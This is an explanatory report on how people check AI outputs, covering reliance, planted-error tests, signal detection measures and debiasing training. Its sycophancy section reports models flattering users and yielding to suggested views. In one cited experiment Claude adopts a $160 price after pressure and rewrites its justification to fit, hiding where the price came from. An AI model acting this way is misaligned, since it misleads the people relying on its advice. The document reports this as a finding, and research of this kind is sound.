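Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for the factual questions, which is that people may have answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and were right most often when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of being right. This doesn't show that sending more messages caused mistakes, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations.

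That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone detecting an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The person answers those 30 correctly and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, of which 49 are right. Together they get 79 right, compared with 70 for the model alone. The gain disappears if the model can also answer every question the person can. The reanalysis found no such pattern in a second task, which asked about long stories that people had no time to read in full, so they could rarely have known the answers.

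In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions after talking to the older GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who only talked to it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time. Reading the arguments may have helped, but people who did so still did no better than if they had accepted the model's answers.

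### Beliefs about AI and the effort of disagreeing

People also bring general beliefs about AI to a check. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 American online workers to verify figures from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

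A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate overall, although sceptics rejected more correct figures. The sceptics' higher overall accuracy may have depended on errors being common, since four of the seven scored figures were wrong. If an AI is nearly always right, sceptics could lose more accuracy by rejecting correct figures than they gain by catching the occasional error.

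The researchers also required half the participants to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The extra work led this group to flag fewer figures, so it missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Its accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. An employer who wants reviewers to flag more errors could let them do so with one click and ask someone else to supply the correction.

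The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of mistyped or invented figures and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules on what to count. Catching the last kind requires understanding the rules, so a reviewer can miss it even after comparing every digit with the source. Neither a bonus for the most accurate workers nor starting with three right or three wrong figures had a meaningful effect.

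### Getting one's own view back from the AI

AI models are sometimes sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an analysis by Anthropic that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The share was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic AI made users more confident in their own position and could make it harder for them to correct misconceptions.

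For *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (July 2026), Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected more than 350,000 recommendations for the price of a T-shirt from two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Without a suggested price, Claude's typical recommendation was $65 and GPT's was $58. When the question itself mentioned a price 20% higher, Claude's average recommendation rose by about $6 and GPT's by about $11. Both models gave less weight to absurd suggestions, such as $1,000.

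The suggestion had a stronger effect when it came after the model had answered. The researchers asked whether the model was sure and added that someone, such as an intern, a manager or a consulting firm, had suggested another price. If the model didn't adopt that price, they repeated the suggestion up to four more times. The table shows how often each model ended up recommending exactly the suggested price.

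| Suggested price | Claude, after one challenge | Claude, after up to five | GPT, after one challenge | GPT, after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% above its usual price | 97.5% | 100% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| About 55% above | 63.6% | 99.3% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| $160 | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude also changed its reasons. In one conversation it recommended $48 as a competitive price for a new brand. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and described the same shirt as a luxury product. A manager who saw only the second answer couldn't tell where the price had come from. But every challenge included a new price, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to "Are you sure?" alone.

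A model can be right to follow a user's view, just as people can be right to agree with each other. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) notes that a model which adopts a user's correct belief may be correcting itself. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models moved further towards a claim when it seemed better supported or came from a more reliable source. It warns that reducing sycophancy may make models less responsive to the information people give them.

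But even sensible updating is a problem for someone who wants a second opinion, because the answer will already include their own view.

Asking a question instead of stating a view can reduce sycophancy. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) put 40 debatable issues to three models in different forms and had two AI models score the replies for signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to questions scored close to zero, about 24 percentage points below replies to statements. Scores were higher when the user sounded more certain. Having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Because the issues had no clear answers, the experiment can't show whether the replies also became more accurate.

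A question can still give away the user's view. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. When the user said they had chosen Luna and then asked whether it was the better choice, models agreed 24 percentage points more often than when the user only asked the question. The increase appeared in 105 of the 106 models. Many newer models resisted a question ending in "right?", but nearly all agreed more often when it ended in "maybe?" instead. Even when the wording was neutral ("Should I go with Luna?" or the same question about the other option), models said yes 71% of the time on average, so a user leaning either way would usually have got approval.

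### When the AI chooses which facts to show

An AI can also reinforce a mistaken belief by showing only facts that fit it, even if every fact is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. After they guessed, a chatbot showed them another sequence. Someone who guessed that the numbers go up by two might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which refutes it. The table gives results for four of the five versions of the chatbot, with confidence measured on a scale of 0 to 100.

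| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Even an unbiased user can make this mistake. Suppose only one in 100 random sequences of even numbers goes up by two each time. Someone who believes the chatbot picks sequences at random will take 8-10-12 as strong evidence for "goes up by two", multiplying the odds of that rule over "even numbers" by 100. But a chatbot that chooses sequences to fit the user's guess would have shown a sequence like that under either rule, so 8-10-12 is not evidence for one over the other. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that such users become more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

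Random sequences worked better than ones chosen to contradict the guess. One likely reason is that a contradiction may eliminate only the current guess, while a random sequence can eliminate several possible rules at once. The puzzle was abstract and nothing depended on the answer, so these effects may be larger or smaller in decisions at work.

### A procedure for a disconfirming check

A disconfirming check is a search for evidence that would show an answer is wrong. Suppose an office manager finds that sick days rose by half after most staff moved into an open-plan office, and suspects the move caused the increase.

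1. Write down your own answer and how sure you are before asking the AI. The manager writes "the move, 70%". Someone with no view should write that down instead.
2. Ask without revealing your answer. The manager opens a fresh session, lists the dates of the move, the flu season and the introduction of a new form for reporting sickness, and asks what could explain the rise. The chatbot answers that the move is the likeliest cause. The manager stays at about 70%, because the chatbot had no facts that the manager lacked.
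3. State what would show the answer to be wrong, and how likely that finding would be in each case. If the move was the cause, sick days should have risen mainly among the people who moved. The manager estimates that there would be only a 10% chance of an equal rise among staff who kept their own rooms if the move was the cause, and a 60% chance if it was not.
4. Search for that finding. The manager compares the two groups' records and finds that sick days rose by about half in both.
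5. Only then weigh the evidence. The odds that the move was the cause started at 7 to 3. Multiplying them by 10 ÷ 60 gives 7 to 18, or 28%. If the records had not shown an equal rise, the probability would have gone up to 84%.

Making the estimates in step 3 before looking at the records prevents the result from influencing them. It also shows whether the search is worth doing, because a finding that is about equally likely either way can't change the answer much.

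None of these experiments tested the whole procedure. The evidence for the individual steps varies:

| Step | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Write down your own answer | Recchia and colleagues had everyone do this, and confidence in wrong answers still rose. They had no comparison group that skipped it, so the case for this step rests on argument. |
| Ask without revealing it | Dubois and colleagues and Parikh found that wording changes how much models agree. They did not test whether users then make better decisions. |
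| State what would show the answer wrong | This rests on argument. The closest test is of the AI-written research suggestions, which did not help. |
| Search for it | Batista and Griffiths found some benefit from contradicting examples and a larger one from random examples, but a chatbot supplied both. |
| Weigh the evidence last | This rests on the arithmetic of Bayes' theorem and on the risk of double counting. |

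The results for random examples suggest also searching without a particular explanation in mind. The manager could read ten randomly chosen sickness records from before the move and ten from after it, and might notice a cause that neither the manager nor the chatbot had considered.

If a non-expert cannot think of any finding that would count against the answer, or doubts that they would recognise one, another 20 minutes of general reading is more likely to increase their confidence than their accuracy. They would do better to defer to the AI if it has a good record on similar questions, or to ask a specialist if a mistake would be serious.

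## Testing whether a person can tell good outputs from bad

The insurance company can find out which of its claims handlers can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones by giving them outputs it has already checked, including some with errors. Watching them at work won't settle this, because nobody knows at the time which answers are wrong.

### Building the test

1. Collect real outputs from the AI system and establish the correct answers without using AI.
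2. Add errors if the sample contains too few, by editing correct outputs to include mistakes the AI has made before.
3. Have each reviewer answer every case alone and state how sure they are.
4. Show the AI's output, then ask for a final answer and a new confidence rating.
5. Compare both answers with the correct ones.

Step 3 makes it possible to sort the results into the four reliance outcomes. A reviewer who can't form a first answer can just accept or reject each output. Reviewers should have the same time and sources they would have at work.

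The errors planted in a test need to resemble the errors people will meet in their real work. The online workers who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues were much better at catching mistyped figures than figures that broke the rules on what to count. A test with only typing errors would overrate people whose real work involves applying rules.

It also helps to try out the test first. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a planted-error test in which an AI reviewer could look up figures in company accounts. Three company names contained a hidden character that made every lookup fail. A human reviewer facing the same fault might have seemed careless.

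### How many errors to plant

A test needs enough wrong outputs to measure how often a reviewer accepts them. If a reviewer accepts 2 out of 10 wrong outputs, the usual 95% range for their true acceptance rate is 6% to 51%. If they accept 8 out of 40, the range narrows to 10% to 35%. When the AI is right 90% of the time, it takes about 400 outputs to find 40 wrong ones, so most testers will want to add some deliberately.

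People judge differently when errors are common than when they are rare. In experiments reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy, knowing what share showed cancerous cells. When the share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells. As the share rose, they missed fewer and wrongly flagged more healthy ones. A majority vote among seven students didn't help at 10%, because voting magnifies whatever mistake most people make.

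The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical image-labelling app. Two-thirds of the images represented real work, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The other third had known answers, which users learned after each response. When 20% of the known-answer images were cancerous, users missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the work images. When half were cancerous, users missed fewer cancerous cells but wrongly flagged more healthy ones, even though the work images had not changed.

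These people were labelling cells, but a reviewer looking for rare errors in AI outputs faces a similar task. If half the outputs in a test are wrong, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors and reject more correct outputs than they would at work. That may have happened in the dengue experiment by von Felten and colleagues.

Checking less when errors are rare can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* set the AI reviewer a notional penalty of three minutes for each lookup and ten hours for each missed error. With those penalties, checking every line was worthwhile only if the stated error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewer did check more as the stated rate rose.

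One solution is to run two tests. A short test with many planted errors shows whether reviewers can recognise a wrong output. A slower test, which mixes planted errors into ordinary work at roughly the AI's usual error rate, shows how often reviewers catch them in practice. Someone must remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 outputs, of which 90 are correct. Reviewer A accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 60% of the wrong ones. Reviewer B accepts 70% of the correct outputs and 20% of the wrong ones.

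| | Correct outputs accepted (of 90) | Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 81 | 4 | 85% |
| Reviewer B | 63 | 8 | 71% |
| Someone who accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90% |

B catches twice as many errors as A but has the lowest score, and someone who accepts every output without reading it has the highest. The score mostly reflects how readily each person accepts outputs, because nearly all the outputs are correct. If only half were correct and everyone kept the same habits, A would score 65%, B 75% and the person who accepts everything 50%. A and B would score the same if two-thirds of the outputs were correct.

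The score also treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. Among these 100 outputs, A wrongly rejects 9 and wrongly accepts 6, while B wrongly rejects 27 and wrongly accepts 2. If a wrong acceptance does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, B's mistakes do less harm in total than A's. If it does less than 2.25 times as much, accepting everything does less harm than using either reviewer. Between those figures, A is the best choice.

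### Measuring discrimination and bias separately

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the general readiness to say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Discrimination is measured by d-prime and response bias by c:

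d-prime = z(share of correct outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

c = −[z(share of correct outputs accepted) + z(share of wrong outputs accepted)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Most spreadsheets calculate it with the function NORM.S.INV.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
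| z for correct outputs accepted | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| z for wrong outputs accepted | 0.25 | −0.84 |
| d-prime | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| c | −0.8 | +0.2 |

A d-prime of 0 means that the person accepts wrong outputs as often as correct ones. An unbiased person would judge about 69% of each kind correctly with a d-prime of 1, and about 84% with a d-prime of 2. A negative c means that the person tends to accept outputs, and a positive c means that they tend to reject them. Person A therefore accepts very readily, while Person B is slightly strict and better at telling the outputs apart.

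If B became as ready to accept as A, the theory predicts that B would accept 93% of correct outputs and 53% of wrong ones. B would then score 88% on the original 100 outputs, compared with A's 85%. Even with the best possible bias, B would score only about 91%, barely more than someone who accepts everything. When an AI is usually right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer must be very good at telling correct outputs from wrong ones to do much better than that.

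The two measures call for different remedies. A manager could ask an overly strict reviewer to accept more outputs, but a reviewer with a low d-prime needs more knowledge, better sources or a different job. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people using AI can perform equally well while applying different thresholds, so overall performance can hide the difference.

In theory, changing the share of wrong outputs changes c but not d-prime, so d-prime should carry over from a test to real work better than c does. But Epping and colleagues cite evidence that rarity can also affect how people evaluate what they see. The difficulty of the errors also matters, so two reviewers' figures are comparable only if they judged the same outputs or equally difficult ones. If a reviewer accepts all or none of the correct outputs, or all or none of the wrong ones, z has no finite value. A common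 fix is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total for each kind of output.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, fake hotel reviews and deepfake videos. People whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d-prime of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also rejected too much advice from an AI that was right 77% of the time overall.

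The best remedy depended on the task. In the hotel review data, the AI was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate, so accepting more of the AI's advice would have helped a great deal. For book reviews, people and the AI were about equally accurate, and people had little bias toward accepting or rejecting its advice, so only getting better at telling good advice from bad would have made much difference.

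An organisation can also rely less on people's ability to tell good outputs from bad. Berger and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions would have been if a person and the AI had answered separately, and a second person who had not seen the AI's answer had settled any disagreement. This would have been 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but would have needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

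### Whether the reviewer's confidence means anything

A reviewer who is often wrong can still be useful if they know when to ask for help. A reviewer is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches the share of their judgements that turn out right. The table shows 100 judgements by an invented reviewer.

| Stated confidence | Judgements | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
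| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

This reviewer is well calibrated when unsure and overconfident when nearly certain. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the rows, weighted by the number of judgements in each row. For this reviewer, it is (20 × 0 + 30 × 10 + 50 × 15) ÷ 100, or 10.5 percentage points.

Good calibration does not guarantee good judgement. Someone who is right 73% of the time and always says "73% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help a manager choose which cases to check. The reviewer in the table is less well calibrated, but their confidence is more informative because it is higher when they are more likely to be right.

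Confidence can also rise without accuracy improving. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a new screen to check an AI agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Anyone who judged the screen by asking users how well they had done would have overrated it.

### Self-ratings and performance tests

A planted-error test takes effort to build, so many organisations ask people to rate their own AI literacy instead. People typically rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". A performance test has questions with right answers. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) cites a 2024 review that found 13 self-report scales and only three performance tests. Researchers have since added several more performance tests, including GLAT, which has 20 questions on generative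 AI, and AICOS, which has a 12-question version for adults.

Self-ratings barely correlate with scores on performance tests. Verí combined three studies that gave people both kinds of measure and found an average correlation of only 0.055, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.16. All three studies came from one research programme, so the average may not hold elsewhere. In two of them, scores on AICOS or its short version correlated at almost 0.6 with another performance test, so the weak correlation with self-ratings is unlikely to mean that the tests measure nothing.

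*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between self-ratings and test scores, even though both measures covered the same topics. The researchers gave 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan a self-rating questionnaire and a test built on the same framework. Correlations between parts of the questionnaire and parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Even at the highest correlation, self-ratings accounted for only about 6% of the differences in test scores. One group of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but scored lower, while another group of 59 rated themselves low but scored close to average. A manager who chose reviewers by self-rating would pick many of the first group and pass over the second.

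Self-ratings of ability also tend to predict behaviour poorly. Verí describes a 2025 study in which GLAT scores predicted people's performance on tasks with a chatbot better than self-rated proficiency did. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) report that French pupils' self-ratings did not robustly predict how they handled a chatbot either.

One questionnaire, the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, did better, perhaps because it asks about habits as well as attitudes. Lau and colleagues developed it in six studies with 1,341 people. It covers whether people verify AI answers, want to understand them and reflect on their use of AI. Verí reports that people with higher scores checked answers more often and in more ways, and judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task.

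People who rate their AI knowledge highly may also be more overconfident. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 Americans use ChatGPT to answer 20 law school admission questions. On average, they got about 13 right but thought they got 16.5. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21. The correlation was 0.20 in a second experiment, where people were offered money for accurate estimates.

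Participants' confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it was right. In the first experiment, confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Using it to tell right answers from wrong ones gave an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

These results don't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. The correlations are small, and the only measure of AI literacy was participants' ratings of themselves, so some may have rated themselves highly on everything. It is also unclear whether using AI caused the overconfidence, because in the second experiment people with and without AI both overestimated their scores by nearly four questions.

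People sometimes underestimate how well they will do. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six test questions they would get right. On average, people in every group predicted too few, including those who had used AI beforehand.

Performance tests also have limits, because knowing about AI is different from catching its mistakes. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) compared a general knowledge test with one based on workplace scenarios, in a robotics training programme for the US Navy. The scenario test better predicted performance on some practical tasks, but the knowledge test was better at predicting how well people explained their choices. Verí found no evidence to justify a workplace pass mark for any of these tests. An employer choosing reviewers would learn more by testing candidates on 40 correct and 40 wrong outputs from the job itself.

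## Teaching probability and resistance to bias

An employer whose reviewers do badly on a planted-error test may want to train them. Single sessions of 15 to 100 minutes have taught people to work out what a positive result means, and some may have made them less one-sided in weighing evidence. But the researchers tested this training with written problems, not with outputs from a working AI system.

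### Working a problem with a double tree

A course in base-rate reasoning has to teach people to turn percentages into counts, as in the earlier example of the AI-text detector. The most successful course that Steib and colleagues tested does this with a double tree. This diagram splits a group by who has a condition, then by test result, and then brings together everyone with the same result.

One of their problems concerns a prenatal screening test for Down syndrome. Among the women who take it, 3% are carrying a child with the condition. The test is positive for 75% of those women and for 5% of the others. A learner who wants to know what a positive result means would:

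1. Sketch the empty tree and write the percentages on its branches.
2. Put 10,000 women in the top box and work downwards, turning each percentage into a count. For example, 3% of 10,000 is 300, and 75% of 300 is 225.
3. Add up the women with the same result and write the totals in a new row underneath.
4. Check that this row adds up to 10,000.
5. Divide the true positives by all the positives: 225 ÷ 710 = 32%.

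The finished tree has five rows:

| Row | Counts |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 |
| By condition | 300 with Down syndrome, 9,700 without |
| By condition and result | With: 225 positive, 75 negative. Without: 485 positive, 9,215 negative |
| By result | 710 positive, 9,290 negative |
| Everyone again | 10,000 |

An ordinary tree stops at the third row, where the positives are in two boxes and the learner has to remember to add them. The fourth row contains the total. It also lets the learner see that 75 of the 9,290 women who test negative (0.8%) are carrying a child with the condition.

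A teacher can use the tree to find the source of a wrong answer. Someone who answers 75% has divided 225 by 300, which gives the test's sensitivity. An answer of 46% comes from dividing the true positives by the false positives (225 ÷ 485) instead of by all positive results. An answer of 42% comes from 300 ÷ 710, which wrongly includes the 75 cases that the test missed.

### How much people learned and remembered

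Steib and colleagues randomly assigned 515 law and medical students to one of four computer courses or to no course. The courses took 32 minutes on average and included a worked example and an exercise with feedback. One taught the double tree, and another taught the probability tree, the percentage-only diagram common in schools. A third taught counts without a diagram. The fourth taught the unit square, a square cut into rectangles whose areas match the percentages.

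The tests gave students percentages and no diagram, and an answer counted as right only if it was within half a percentage point of the correct value. The table shows the estimated share of right answers for a student with an average school mathematics grade, based on the researchers' statistical model.

| Group | Before | Straight after | About eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree | 15% | 72% | 57% |
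| Probability tree | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| Counts without a diagram | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square | 15% | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

The untrained students improved by 11 percentage points from taking a second test, so the fair measure of a course is its lead over that group. The double-tree course led by 46 points straight after training and by 32 points eight weeks later. The other three courses led by 28 to 32 points at first, but by only 8 to 13 points later.

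The students' rough notes help explain what lasted. Eight weeks later, 78% of the probability-tree group still drew their diagram, but they got fewer than half the problems right. Evidently, remembering a diagram that contained only percentages was not enough. Half of the double-tree group still drew a double tree with counts. Only 22% of the unit-square group drew a unit square, perhaps because it is hard to draw to scale when the base rate is very low.

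Students with better school mathematics grades did better before any teaching, and most of the courses widened the gap. The exception was the double tree, which at first produced similar gains whatever the student's grade. But by the eight-week test, in the model's estimates, students with better grades had kept more of what they learned from it. Students with lower grades may need a refresher sooner.

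Students seem to have learned more than a set of steps to follow. They did about as well on problems from the other profession's field, and on questions about negative results, which the worked examples and exercises had not covered.

### Counts, formulas and shorter courses

Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, tested a one-hour class that taught 577 final-year medical students to draw ordinary tree diagrams filled with counts. The students answered the same two non-medical questions just before and just after the class. One used percentages and asked how likely a poisonous mushroom is to be red if 20% of the mushrooms in a forest are red, and 20% of the red ones and 5% of the others are poisonous. (The answer is 50%.) The other gave counts of the men inside and outside a town's choir.

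| Question | Right before the class | Right after the class |
|---|---|---|
| In percentages | 36% | 64% |
| In counts | 68% | 89% |

Trained students did about as well with percentages as untrained students did with counts, although the choir question may have been slightly easier. An organisation that buys an AI system could therefore restate the supplier's percentages as counts to help its staff even before they take a course. The size of the training effect is less certain because the study had no untrained group. Feufel and colleagues consider it implausible that seeing two questions once could explain the gain, but untrained students in the other experiment also improved, so practice may account for part of it. The study also did not retest students later.

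A randomised trial in South Korea, *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students' estimation* (2024), compared two ways of teaching the same probability calculation. The 231 medical students each watched a 15-minute video about either filling a tree diagram with counts or putting percentages into a formula. Immediately afterwards, the tree group averaged 87% on a multiple-choice test and the formula group 86%. A month later they averaged 72% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance.

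Among students with no earlier training in the subject, the tree group did better both a month later (75% vs 59%) and on problems outside medicine (83% vs 66%). These results come from only part of the sample and need repeating. For now, they support starting beginners on counts, but give little reason to retrain people who already use the formula correctly.

### Training against confirmation bias

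Confirmation bias is harder to teach against because no formula shows which evidence to look for. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people play a computer game or watch a video once. Both reduced bias, and the improvement was still there two months later. The game worked better, possibly because it gave players practice and feedback on their own choices.

In the game aimed at confirmation bias, the player is an amateur detective searching for a missing neighbour. Eight of the decisions tempt the player to look only for evidence that supports a theory. After each episode, experts explain the biases, and the player gets practice problems and a report on their choices. In one type of problem, a cake made with margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients has turned out well, and the player must test whether the honey was responsible. The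 game teaches players to bake another cake with sugar instead of honey and everything else the same, because an equally good cake would show that the honey wasn't needed.

The scales that measured confirmation bias used similar puzzles, so players may have scored better only because they had learned to solve that kind of puzzle. Daniel Kahneman, a founder of research on such biases, doubted that training would help people when nothing reminded them of it. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* quotes him as saying, "Unfortunately, the world doesn't provide cues."

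Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested that objection in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Graduate business students in Paris signed up to play the game on different dates. They also had to solve an unannounced case in one of their ordinary classes, without being told it was connected to the game. Of the 290 students analysed, 182 had played the game before the case and 108 had not.

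The case put each student in charge of a motor-racing team that could race, at the risk of an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. The story and the possible winnings favoured racing. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures at races without failures. Only students who compared the two graphs, which had different scales, would see that failure was almost certain in that day's cold. The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

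Most students made the wrong choice, which was to race, even after training. The share was 72.2% among untrained students and 58.8% among trained ones, a difference of 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained rate (13.4 ÷ 72.2). The article and a university repository's abstract give this reduction as 29%, but the abstract on the publisher's website gives 19%, which matches the results.

The students chose their own training dates, so those who signed up early might already have been better decision-makers. The trained group scored slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking, but the effect remained when the researchers adjusted for that score and for grades. It also remained among the 94 students who had played the game within three days before or after the case. In that group, 48.0% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 72.7% of the untrained.

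It is harder to rule out that the game only made students more cautious, because withdrawing was both the right choice and the cautious one. More cautious students would do better in this case but worse in one where racing was right. The researchers controlled for students' confidence in their decisions, and the effect remained, but being unsure is different from being cautious. A second case in which racing was right would have shown whether the training helped students tell when to race or just made them more likely to withdraw.

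The students' written reasons fit either explanation. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not clearly more against it (1.23 compared with 1.08). The game may have made them less inclined to argue for their first idea without making them much better at finding contrary evidence. The students might also have written these reasons to justify a decision they had already made.

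How long the effect lasts is also uncertain. Among students who had trained up to 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained six or seven weeks earlier. The difference could be due to chance, but the later group had only 57 students, too few to show that the training had kept its full effect.

### Risk analysts and the missing comparison group

Professionals might respond to such training differently from students. For *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025), Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues recruited 71 analysts who had helped to assess the risks facing a European country, such as floods and terrorism, along with 118 master's students. Both groups had about 40 minutes of training, with a lecture on biases and a group exercise using the motor-racing case. They completed questionnaires before and after the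 training on the same day, and 56 analysts and 116 students gave usable answers to both.

The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students from the start, even on questions unrelated to national risks. After the session, both groups' scores improved by similar amounts, although neither group was free of the bias.

Everyone received the training, so the study can't show how much of the improvement the training caused. People may have done better because they had seen similar puzzles earlier that day. The researchers gave half of each group the two questionnaires in the opposite order, which controls for one being easier but not for practice. Analysts and students made similar gains, but practice could have helped both groups. Stronger evidence would require a comparison group that completed both questionnaires before the training, and a test some weeks later would show whether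 any benefit lasted.

The study gives some reason to think that experienced professionals are less prone to confirmation bias than students. The difference existed before the training and remained when the researchers controlled for age, education and earlier knowledge of biases. Something else about the people who become risk analysts could still explain it.

### Why people still think they are less biased than others

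The bias blind spot is the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people. Heerma van Voss and colleagues measured it on a scale from −6 to 6, where 0 means that people consider themselves as biased as the average person and a positive score means they consider themselves less biased. Analysts and students both averaged about 1 or more before the training. Their scores fell afterwards but stayed clearly above zero. Sellier and colleagues found a similar pattern, with trained students averaging 0.88 and untrained students 1.27.

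The usual explanation is that people look for bias in others by watching what they do, but look for it in themselves by examining their own thoughts. A detective who suspects a particular woman is aware that the face match looks convincing, but not of how the suspicion made it look that way. The detective can search honestly for signs of bias and find none. Learning the definition of confirmation bias doesn't make this process easier to notice, although it may make the bias easier to recognise in a colleague.

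Heerma van Voss and colleagues cite earlier research which found that intelligence doesn't protect people from the bias blind spot. In their own data, people's blind-spot scores didn't correlate with how much confirmation bias they showed. Someone who feels unbiased after a course is therefore no more likely to be right than someone who has doubts. The earlier research also found that people notice bias in algorithms more readily than in themselves, so a reviewer who has just taken a course on bias might become more suspicious of the AI than of their own first answer.

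Evidence about one's own behaviour may counter bias better than further reflection. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites an argument that people may not recognise their own fallibility until they are confronted with it personally. A reviewer could record which outputs they checked and whether each one agreed with their first answer. Suppose they opened the source for 16 of 20 outputs that disagreed, but for only 3 of 20 that agreed. Some difference is reasonable, because agreement can be evidence that an output is correct, but a gap that large would be hard to justify.

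### Whether the skills carry over to AI outputs

Some of the problems that Steib and colleagues set involved automated alarms. In one, face recognition software looks for banned football fans. With a base rate of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, only 29% of its alarms are correct. Other problems involved plagiarism software and COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The same calculation therefore applies to AI, at least in theory.

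But these problems, like those in the earlier experiments on base rates, supplied all three rates. A course could therefore improve a security guard's arithmetic without making the guard more likely to look for a base rate when an alarm goes off, or to act on the result. The arithmetic is also the easiest part to do with a spreadsheet, so noticing when to do it may be more valuable.

Sellier and colleagues provide the best evidence that people can use their training without a reminder, but they studied only one decision. The case they used also gave students the graphs they needed to find the right answer. A non-expert checking a chatbot's legal answer has to find the evidence themselves and recognise what it means. That takes subject knowledge, which people don't get from training in how to test a belief.

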